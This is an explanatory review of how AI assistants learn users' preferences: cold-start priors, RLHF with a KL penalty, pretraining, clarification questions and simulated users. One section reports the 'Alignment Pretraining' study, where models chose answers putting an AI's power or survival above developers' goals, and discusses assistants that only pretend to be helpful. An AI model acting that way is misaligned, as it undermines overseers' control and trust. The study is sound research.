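A new user usually has something in common with earlier ones. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps an assistant explain its answers in the way a user prefers. Each simulated user cared about two to four of the 15 answer features that the assistant could ask about, such as formal definitions or humour. The researchers scored the answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

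| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other users' average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Five questions chosen by CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |
| Five questions, trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Five questions, language model without special training | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |

Most of the benefit came from the average, before the assistant asked any questions. CAPE, the researchers' own method, added four to six points with five questions. It learns which preferences tend to go together from complete profiles of other users. It then updates its beliefs about the new user by Bayes' rule and asks the question that should reveal the most. For instance, if someone strongly dislikes a conversational tone, it next asks about formal definitions. Without these correlations, asking questions improved very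 little on the average.

Reinforcement learning did worse, even with the same information about preferences. Its only feedback was a score at the end of each conversation, which didn't identify the useful questions. In mathematics, it ended up asking every user the same questions in the same order. The weak result in the last row involved an older, small language model, but Bose and colleagues also cite a finding that 29% of frontier models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a worse answer than a generic one.

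Real users may not answer as consistently as simulated ones. An average over other users also serves people with unusual tastes badly, and their data takes effort to collect because someone has to supply the complete profiles. An assistant that keeps all its data on the user's machine, as Coco does, protects the user's privacy but can't pass on what it learns to the next user.

Developers have several other ways to provide a starting point. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model proposes a prior over a new user's preferences from whatever is known about them, without records of past choices. The user's own choices then update this prior. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trains a proactive assistant on many simulated people, then adapts it to the real user.

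### Learning more from each interaction

Faster learning also shortens the cold start. *T-POP* (2025) has the user choose between two answers at a time and uses these choices to steer a language model towards the user's preferences without retraining it. Another method that uses such comparisons needs about ten per user, according to *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

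Wan and colleagues instead train a model to learn about its user during an ordinary conversation. After each turn, the model receives an extra reward for any improvement in its belief about the user's type. Suppose a tutoring model thinks a student is equally likely to be someone who likes hands-on activities or someone who learns best from stories. It asks which the student prefers, the student says "stories", and the probability it assigns to the correct type rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In the simplest version, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the model receives an extra 0.4 for the question. Adding rewards of this form doesn't change which policy is best in the long run, but it gives the model immediate feedback that the question was useful. The model trained this way learned more about simulated users than one trained without the extra reward.

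### Acting only when confident

An assistant can avoid most of the early losses by holding back until it is confident. It needs less confidence to make a suggestion than to act on its own, because a bad suggestion is easier to correct than a bad action. If the right help saves a user ten seconds and a bad suggestion takes five seconds to read and dismiss, the assistant breaks even when one suggestion in three is right. A new assistant can therefore start with suggestions and act on its own later.

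But caution can slow learning. An assistant that rarely offers help gets few reactions to learn from, and the rejections it does get may teach it to offer even less. The PPO assistant in Minecraft got stuck similarly, learning to place almost no blocks. To prevent this, Coco also searches its records for moments when it stayed silent and the user then repeated the same operation many times, got stuck or asked an AI for help. It treats these as missed opportunities and learns to speak up in similar situations. Some of these guesses will be wrong, and the user finds out only when Coco interrupts at a bad moment.

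## How do current assistants use pretraining, and why?

Almost every current assistant starts from a pretrained model. Coco, for example, had only a week to learn when its users wanted help, but the model it ran on could already recognise what they were doing on a computer.

### From text to assistant

Developers traditionally pretrain a model, then use supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human ratings, tasks whose results a program can check, or conversations with simulated users.

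Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a recent variation. The model first learned to predict 30 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) from web pages, books, academic papers, news and computer code. The developers tried to exclude anything written by AI. They then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, giving more weight to science, mathematics and programming. Next, they made three copies and used reinforcement learning to train each on different tasks.

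| Copy | What it practised | Where the reward came from |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Millions of problems, mostly in mathematics and physics, plus programming puzzles | Comparison with a known answer, or tests of the code |
| Agent | Repairs to real software, and tasks such as booking travel with simulated tools | Hidden tests, the final state of a database, AI judges |
| Helpfulness and safety | Ordinary requests, difficult instructions, harmful requests | Predicted human ratings, AI judges, simple rules such as a word limit |

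Finally, they fine-tuned one model to copy good answers from all three, then gave it a short round of reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning therefore came before this supervised fine-tuning.

People can't rate every answer during training, so a reward model predicts their ratings. Raters scored several answers to the same request from 1 to 5, and the developers fine-tuned a version of their own pretrained model to predict these scores. The reward for a new answer is the probability that the reward model assigns to a score of 5. In one check, the reward model predicted a score of at least 3 for 87.8% of the answers that broke the safety policy. A separate AI judge therefore checks safety first, and an unsafe answer gets the minimum reward however well written it is.

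Checkable tasks avoid this problem, but their descriptions can be too vague. Many descriptions of software faults said little more than "fix things", while the hidden tests required something specific. Microsoft AI had an AI agent rewrite these descriptions to match the tests. This made the reward fairer, but the model then practised on tasks whose goals were already spelled out, whereas finding out the goal is part of the task in an assistance game.

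The model learned from trillions of words written by people, although its developers describe it as trained "from scratch". They mean that it didn't copy other companies' models and that its reinforcement learning began without examples of written-out reasoning.

### The pretrained model as a prior

In its standard form, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

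Here $x$ is a request from the collection $D$, $y$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the reward and $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ of noisy rationality. The trade-off between earning reward and staying close to $\pi_0$ is the same as in the Diplomacy and Hanabi agents that were kept close to human play.

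For a single request, the objective can be rearranged into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the solution. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

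Suppose a model has three possible answers to a request. The third is the best, but the model almost never produces it.

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | After, $\beta = 0.5$ | After, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.001 |
| Useful | 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.999 |
| Brilliant but unheard of | 2 | $10^{-94}$ | $4 \times 10^{-93}$ | $4 \times 10^{-89}$ |

A weaker penalty makes the useful answer almost certain but leaves the brilliant one practically impossible. Korbak and Perez treat the pretrained model as a prior in the sense that an answer with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability, whatever the reward.

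Real training is less strict than the formula. A neural network rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. Also, $\pi_0$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, where a few examples can make an unlikely answer likely before reinforcement learning begins. Some developers also drop the KL penalty. Microsoft AI's published objective has no such penalty and instead limits how far the model can change in each update. Without the penalty, the best answer could eventually become the most likely from any starting probability above zero, but only if the model produces it during training.

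### Finding something to reward

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Suppose a question has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and an untrained model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible answers, so the model will be right about once in $10^{94}$ tries. Even if $10^{20}$ different wordings were acceptable, it would need about $10^{74}$ tries to get one right. A pretrained model that is right 1% of the time will get its first reward after about 100 tries.

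This matters most when the reward is all or nothing. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. Its training algorithm, which Microsoft AI adapted, makes a group of attempts at each problem and scores each one against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

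Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in ten is right, the right one has an $A_i$ of 3 and each wrong one has an $A_i$ of −0.33. If every attempt fails, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing. Microsoft AI has the model make up to 128 attempts per problem and trains only on problems that it solves between 10% and 80% of the time.

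DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning in between. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek started from its pretrained model V3, told it what format to use for its reasoning, and rewarded it for accurate answers in that format. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, it began to write longer answers and go back over its own work.

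R1-Zero did without human examples of how to reason at length, but it relied on pretraining. When reinforcement learning began, the model could already solve about one problem in six and follow an instruction in ordinary language. Its results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning can do without human data, though people sometimes take them as evidence of that.

Researchers disagree about how much such training adds. The Decoder mentions a paper suggesting that the training gives a model no new capabilities and only makes better use of those it has. Still, it is a large practical gain if a model goes from giving a correct answer one time in six to giving it most of the time. After mastering easier problems, a model may also start to solve some it never solved before, so its initial success rate need not be a permanent limit.

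The exploration argument supports starting with behaviour that is better than random, but that behaviour doesn't have to come from people. The argument is strongest for tasks like writing, where random attempts almost never earn a reward. In Go, by contrast, even a game between two players who move at random has a winner, so a program gets useful rewards from its first game.

### Practice with simulated users

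Conversation has the same difficulty, because an assistant that never asks a good question can't be rewarded for one. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight games in which an assistant interacts with a user. In one, the user makes a vague request and the assistant has to ask for the missing details. In another, it has to find out what sort of flight, hotel or restaurant the user would like. They trained small versions of the language model Qwen3 on five of the games and kept the other three for testing.

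First, they fine-tuned each model on about 1,000 of the best conversations in which GPT-4o had played both the assistant and the user. Then they used reinforcement learning, with a larger Qwen3 model as the user. In the most successful version, the reward for a correct guess was 1 on the first turn, 0.8 on the second and 0.41 on the fifth, and every turn in the conversation shared it. Training could therefore make a question more likely if it led to a good guess, even if the question had no reward of its own.

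Supervised fine-tuning was critical. Models without it started lower and soon stopped improving, while models with it kept improving, with gains of more than 100% in some games. The next table shows the combined effect of both kinds of training on the smallest model. Scores are not comparable between games.

| Game | Used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out travel preferences | Yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
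| Work out a hidden rule for numbers | Yes | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Handle a customer's request with tools | Yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Solve a mystery story | Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Change the user's mind | Yes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Guess what the user is thinking of | No | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Ask about missing details | No | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Answer questions by searching the web | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The gains were much smaller in the games kept for testing. The 0.12-point rise in the guessing game amounts to five more correct answers out of 41. The models apparently learned a lot about the games they were trained on and only a little about dealing with users in general.

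Training with examples and practice helped more than using a larger pretrained model. This training raised the small model's average over all the tasks from 0.29 to 0.53, while a Qwen3 model eight times the size averaged 0.31 without it. Every model in the study was pretrained, so the experiment shows what examples and practice add to pretraining, but not what would happen without pretraining.

It also depends on the simulated users being realistic. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that even GPT-5 was not much better than a far smaller model at imitating particular users. Qian and colleagues tried two games with five doctoral students in place of the simulated user, and the small model's score in the guessing game rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The students were told not to reveal the answer, but they gave more helpful hints than the simulated user did. The result is encouraging,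 but five computer scientists who treat the game as a joint effort are not typical users.

### Language and conventions

A model pretrained on human text starts with a language its users understand. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily preserve it, because a reward for the right answer doesn't measure how readable the reasoning is. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the switching to a base model that had learned several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

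For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek therefore brought back human conventions in four steps:

1. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It used reinforcement learning with an additional reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the model again on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks such as writing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, puts this mixture at about 800,000 examples.
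4. It used reinforcement learning again to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

Nature Asia reports that, in the version published in *Nature*, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics test and R1 scored 79.8%. R1's extra training steps made little difference to its mathematics and mainly helped people who had to read its answers.

Microsoft AI met the same problem in 2026, when words from other languages began to appear in its model's reasoning as the reasoning grew longer. They also tended to appear when training became unstable. The developers added a bonus of 0.5 for reasoning entirely in English and reduced it by 0.0025 for each word in another language. Similarly, in Lowe and colleagues' picture game, agents drifted away from English during self-play unless they also kept training on human examples. Later training needs some way to preserve the conventions that a model learns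 in pretraining.

### Human values, and what an AI is expected to do

Models also learn from text what people want and approve of, and developers now rely on this knowledge when they let a language model judge answers. For example, Microsoft AI wrote a style guide that asks for warmth without flattery, and had a model grade answers as having no style problems, minor ones or major ones. This worked better than finer scales or detailed checklists for each request. Microsoft AI attributes this to the coarse scale leaving the judge freer to interpret the guide sensibly, which helps only if the judge already has a fair idea of what people mean by words like "warmth" and "flattery".

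But a model can know what people value without acting on it. Its pretraining text also includes research papers, news and science fiction that describe how AI systems behave, and much of this is about AI turning against people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model learns to behave as such texts describe. They pretrained four language models on 500 billion tokens each, plus 50 billion in a later stage, and varied only the text about AI. Two models received additional documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either badly or well. Other language models wrote these documents.

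The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it pursue either the developers' goals or the assistant's own. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned answer, which puts the AI's power or survival above what its developers intend.

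| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and it also helped in situations the documents didn't cover. The effect partly survived later training. After the same supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model with good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unmodified model. Both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

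Models don't always end up behaving like the AI described in their pretraining data. In one result, after the later training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the unmodified one. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour clearly described in the pretraining data may be easier to train away. So pretraining seems to have a lasting effect, but its direction is hard to predict.

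These results may not apply to larger assistants. The models had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than leading models, and the researchers pretrained only one of each kind. They did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning or checkable tasks. Their later safety training focused on misuse by people rather than an AI's own ambitions, and training that targeted those ambitions directly might have removed more of the difference. The models also chose between two written answers, which is very different from acting on them.

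*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests why some tendencies might survive even thorough fine-tuning. A model that learns it is supposed to be an AI assistant has to infer the rest of the character from its pretraining text. It could infer that such an assistant is sincerely helpful or only pretends to be. Both characters would give the same answers in training, so rewarding good answers couldn't separate them. This is an argument, not an experimental result. It resembles the poker example, in which Alice's call was consistent with opposite goals.

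### Cost

Pretraining takes a lot of computing, but developers do it once and use the result many times. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, which are widely used for AI. Qian and colleagues started with models of similar size that others had already pretrained. Their supervised fine-tuning took about an hour on four chips, and their reinforcement learning took a day and a half on eight, for a total of about 292 chip-hours. The chips and models differ a little, but starting from a pretrained model clearly saved them most of the computing.

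Text also provides more feedback than reward does. A model training on a 1,000-token text makes about 1,000 predictions, each checked against what the writer wrote. If the model instead writes an answer of that length and is graded only pass or fail, it gets one result, which carries at most one bit of information. If it passes only 1% of the time, the result carries about 0.08 bits on average.

Pretraining saves the most time for users. One run of reinforcement learning in *UserRL* could need almost four million replies from the simulated user. If people wrote those replies at ten seconds each, they would spend more than 10,000 hours on them, even though the models could already hold a conversation before the run began.

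A developer can make much of the change to an assistant's values late in training, without paying to repeat pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, the finished model chose misaligned answers 15.2% of the time. Spreading ten times as many documents over the whole of training lowered this only to 13.2%.

### How much progress still comes from pretraining?

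In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that pretraining remains the foundation. It had been reasonable to doubt this in 2025, when most of the attention went to reinforcement learning. Pachocki describes the many other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

The published evidence uses a measure called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, so a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI measured 13 of its models, before any fine-tuning, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their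 training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since then. This means the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

The same data show how far assistants can improve without better pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must therefore have come from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. Gains from pretraining resumed only with GPT-5.3. The sample of code was small, so the exact size of the recent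 acceleration is uncertain.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much factors other than pretraining contribute to progress in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, as measured by perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose about half as fast as they did for the best such models overall (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge that later training lets it access.

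The kind of knowledge a model gains also matters for an assistant. OpenAI tested its models on code, so its figures show that they are getting better at predicting what programmers write, but not whether they are getting better at working out what a particular person wants.

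## What does pretraining leave unlearned about a user's goal?

An assistant asked for restaurants in Mumbai may have learned from pretraining which ones people praise and that visitors usually want local food, but not that the traveller asking avoids spicy dishes. General knowledge like this can still help a lot. In the test by Bose and colleagues, other users' average preferences provided most of the benefit of personalisation. The rest depends on facts about a particular person on a particular day, which the assistant has to learn from that person.

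### Why assistants guess instead of asking

The assistant could ask the traveller which foods they avoid, but Laidlaw and colleagues noted that RLHF discourages questions because it rewards each reply separately. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and a reply scores 1 if it fits what the user meant and 0 otherwise. A guess scores 0.5 on average. A question scores 0 because it contains no answer, so training makes guessing more likely. If the developer scored the whole conversation instead and deducted 0.1 for the extra turn, asking and then answering correctly would score 0.9, and training would favour asking.

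*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants code that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote a program that also removed capital letters, punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. A second model first asked how the user wanted the program to work. An AI judge rated the first reply more helpful, and it did look more complete. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored clearly higher only when the researchers scored what happened over the next few turns.

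GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous questions in one test. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, rarely asked anything when it had more time to reason. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

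### How much do models find out?

The Mumbai example comes from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can discover preferences that users don't volunteer. A simulated user has up to three hidden preferences and reveals them only in answer to questions. After each answer, the assistant attempts the task, and a judge checks whether the result satisfies every preference. The assistant can ask up to ten questions when the task is to give advice or summarise a text. A third task is Twenty Questions, in which the hidden fact is an object. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge.

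The assistants were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. Tsaknakis and colleagues give the overall range of success rates as 32% to 98%, though some individual results were lower. With three preferences to discover, every model succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% on shopping.

General knowledge of people helps a model choose its questions. GPT-4o mini asked the traveller about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5 asked about them only in its fifth, after asking about regions of India, then the dishes of one state, then festivals. But in the advice task, the most common mistakes were ignoring or contradicting a preference the model had already learned, or following it only partly.

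The researchers also tried a more active user for the summaries. The assistant showed a draft with each question, and the user could comment on the draft instead of answering. The table gives the share of summaries that satisfied all three preferences.

| Text to summarise | Claude 3.5 Haiku, user only answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku, user also comments | GPT-4o mini, user only answers | GPT-4o mini, user also comments |
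|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 78% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Wikipedia articles | 67% | 80% | 71% | 98% |
| Patents | 80% | 96% | 64% | 100% |

The models could usually write the right summary once the user told them what was wrong with the draft, but Tsaknakis and colleagues think real users rarely put in this much effort.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a person who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the person's current account, triggering overdraft fees. The person left out part of the goal because they had the wrong idea of what the chatbot would do.

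To test for this kind of mistake, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 formal planning problems about tasks such as stacking blocks and operating satellites. In each problem, a person has two to six goals, tells the robot only some of them, and is wrong about some facts of the starting situation. A language model is given the stated goals and the plan the person expects the robot to follow, and has to name all the goals. Many things would be true at the end of that plan, but the person wants only some of them.

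The main comparison used Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, two fairly recent open-weight models that are much weaker than the leading assistants. Mistral-Small-24B, from early 2025, and Llama-3.3-70B, from late 2024, failed to finish many of the problems. Each model first tried to name the goals directly, then tried again after asking questions, which another language model answered on the person's behalf. The table averages the results over the five kinds of problem.

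| | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, after questions | Qwen3.5, no questions | Qwen3.5, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld goals found | 39% | 54% | 58% | 55% |
| Found every withheld goal and added no wrong ones | 22% | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| Answers with wrong goals added | 17% | 33% | 11% | 37% |

Asking questions helped Gemma find more goals but didn't help Qwen on average, and both models added wrong goals much more often afterwards. These results are partly due to the model that answered the questions, which sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant would do by asking a person, but it does show that a model can ask relevant questions and still draw the wrong conclusions from the answers.

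### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Wu and colleagues changed the reward so that a model could learn when to ask. Their method, CollabLLM, starts with a pretrained and fine-tuned model and scores each reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the reply, $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a possible continuation. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays the user to produce these continuations. $R^*$ scores the resulting conversation for success at the task and for how engaging an AI judge finds it, then subtracts a penalty for length. Training favours the replies with the highest average scores.

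The researchers applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model did worse at helping simulated users write documents when they applied the same kind of score to the reply alone, without looking ahead. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and the amount of computing needed.

They then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the CollabLLM version. People took 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the instructed model. The instructed model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and over".

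The paper also reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This matches the percentage-point difference between the shares of people who rated their document "very good", 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the original model. Average ratings were much closer. According to Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, an article about the project, CollabLLM beat the better of the other two assistants by 0.12 points out of 10 for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, and saved 129 seconds.

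Training also made CollabLLM sometimes ask for clarification when it didn't need to. In the test where GPT-4o asked for clarification on about 15% of the ambiguous questions, CollabLLM did so on about 53%. But it also asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. The researchers had trained it on coding problems and tested it on questions about passages of text, so it had learned a general habit of asking but had only partly learned when to ask.

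### Users who don't know what they want

Asking the user a question doesn't help if they can't answer it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what kind. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that they want something restrained but personal. The person in Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit likewise has to try the options before knowing which is best.

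Kim and colleagues represent such a user's wishes as a tree that runs from vague to specific. Someone may begin by wanting a poem with an animal in it. Below "an animal" is "a pet", and below that are "a cat" and "indoors". The simulated user can discover a wish only after discovering the vaguer one above it, and can talk only about wishes they have discovered. A poem about a dog could make them realise that they want a pet. If they haven't yet thought of a cat, asking "what type of pet?" doesn't help, but suggesting a cat or showing them a poem about one does. Near misses also help a little, because people learn what they want partly by seeing things they don't want.

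The reward for a reply is the number of wishes it helps the user discover, minus a penalty of up to 1 for length:

$$R = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda \max(0,\, n - \tau),\, 1\big)$$

$I_t$ is the set of wishes discovered by turn $t$, and $n$ is the length of the reply. The penalty begins at length $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets how fast it grows. A reply that reveals two wishes therefore earns at least 1 point, however long it is.

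The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on conversations with these simulated users. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen3 uncovered 45% of the wishes that some models found and others missed, compared with 35% for the original and 39% for the original with instructions to help users explore. It also wrote about a third less text than the instructed model. Before training, Qwen3 almost always produced one draft and then kept revising it. Afterwards, it switched more often between offering several options and developing one.

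CollabLLM uncovered slightly fewer wishes than the Llama model it started from, 37% compared with 38%. Kim and colleagues blame its habit of asking questions that the rules of the simulation prevent users from answering. The result is therefore partly due to those rules, but Kim and colleagues' own models also did at least as well as CollabLLM with the simulated users that Wu and colleagues designed.

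In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the DiscoverLLM model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen3 and 72% for the instructed version. With about 25 people per group, the difference between DiscoverLLM and the original is one person. The comments are more informative than the ratings, as participants found the original repetitive and some said that DiscoverLLM had anticipated what they wanted.

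An assistant that suggests options may shape a user's wishes as well as uncover them. The simulated user has a fixed tree of wishes, which the assistant can reveal but not change. A real person might settle for an option because the assistant suggested it, and the assistant would be rewarded as if it had discovered an existing wish. This is a milder form of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about manipulative advertising.

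### Goals in ordinary language

The original assistance game assumes that the user has one fixed goal from a known set. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. Its Open-Universe Assistance Game replaces the single hidden goal $\theta$ with a set of goals that can change as people talk. A user may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has met.

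No one can solve this game exactly, because the possible goals include anything a person can put into words. The researchers' method, GOOD, relies on a pretrained model instead. The model proposes sets of goals that would fit the conversation, removes unlikely ones, and compares the rest in pairs, picking the more likely set each time. A set with $\alpha$ wins and $\beta$ losses gets an estimated strength of $\alpha / (\alpha + \beta)$. The assistant acts on the strongest candidates and can ask about the weaker ones.

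In a small test with 30 multiple-choice questions, coming up with the right answer was harder than picking it from a list. When the list of 20 candidates included the right answer, comparing candidates in pairs found it every time, while asking the model to pick the most likely one succeeded only 59% to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, comparing pairs succeeded 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. Pretraining matters here because it determines which goals the assistant thinks of, and a goal missing from the list is like one with a prior probability of zero.

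In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed an assistant that only reread the conversation, though GOOD used somewhat more computing power. Language models both simulated the users and scored the results, but in a smaller check their rankings mostly agreed with human judges' rankings.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, tested a similar idea with 12 people who steered a robot arm. A language model proposes goals based on the scene, such as opening the oven, and the person's movements raise or lower the probability of each one. When the person picks up a sponge, the model can add "clean the plate" to the list. If the movements fit none of the proposed goals, the robot gives full control back to the person, which limits the damage when the right goal is missing. People spent less time steering with this system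 than with earlier ones and were more satisfied.

### When is a question worth asking?

The earlier example of acting, waiting or asking had only two possible goals. REVOIR, the method introduced in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, makes a similar choice for requests in ordinary language, without extra training. A language model lists what the user might mean and weights each possibility. It then simulates the answers to a question and estimates how much better the assistant would do after hearing them than by acting now. The assistant asks only if this improvement is greater than the burden on the user.

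Suppose a person asks a household robot for an omelette. The robot estimates a 0.7 probability that the person wants ordinary milk in it and a 0.3 probability that they want non-dairy milk. The right omelette is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0, so cooking immediately with ordinary milk is worth 0.7 points on average. If we subtract 0.1 points for the person's effort in reading and answering a question, asking first is worth 0.9 points, so the robot should ask.

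The best choice changes if the person can send the omelette back. Three times in ten the first one is wrong, the person spends 0.1 on saying so, and the robot makes the right one. Cooking immediately is now worth

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.97$$

which is better than asking. If a wrong omelette also wastes ingredients worth $w$, the value falls to $0.97 - 0.3w$, and asking becomes better again once $w$ is above about 0.23. An assistant should therefore ask more before deleting files than before drafting an email.

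REVOIR also differs from methods that ask whichever question would reduce uncertainty the most. If the robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer a blue plate or a white one, asking about the plate would provide 1 bit of information, compared with 0.88 for asking about the milk. But the answer would be almost useless if the plate hardly affects how pleased the person is.

The researchers tested REVOIR on household tasks in which a simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Using Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences. An assistant that always asked satisfied roughly as many but asked eleven times as many questions. Seeing examples of other users' preferences raised REVOIR's rate to between 56% and 59%, even though it could already ask questions. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%.

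In a separate question-answering task, some of the simulated users could correct the assistant's answers. Of the methods tested on a small Llama model, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could do this. However, it looks only one question ahead, so it may miss cases where two questions together would be useful. Its developers have not yet tested it with real users.

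### Are simulated users like people?

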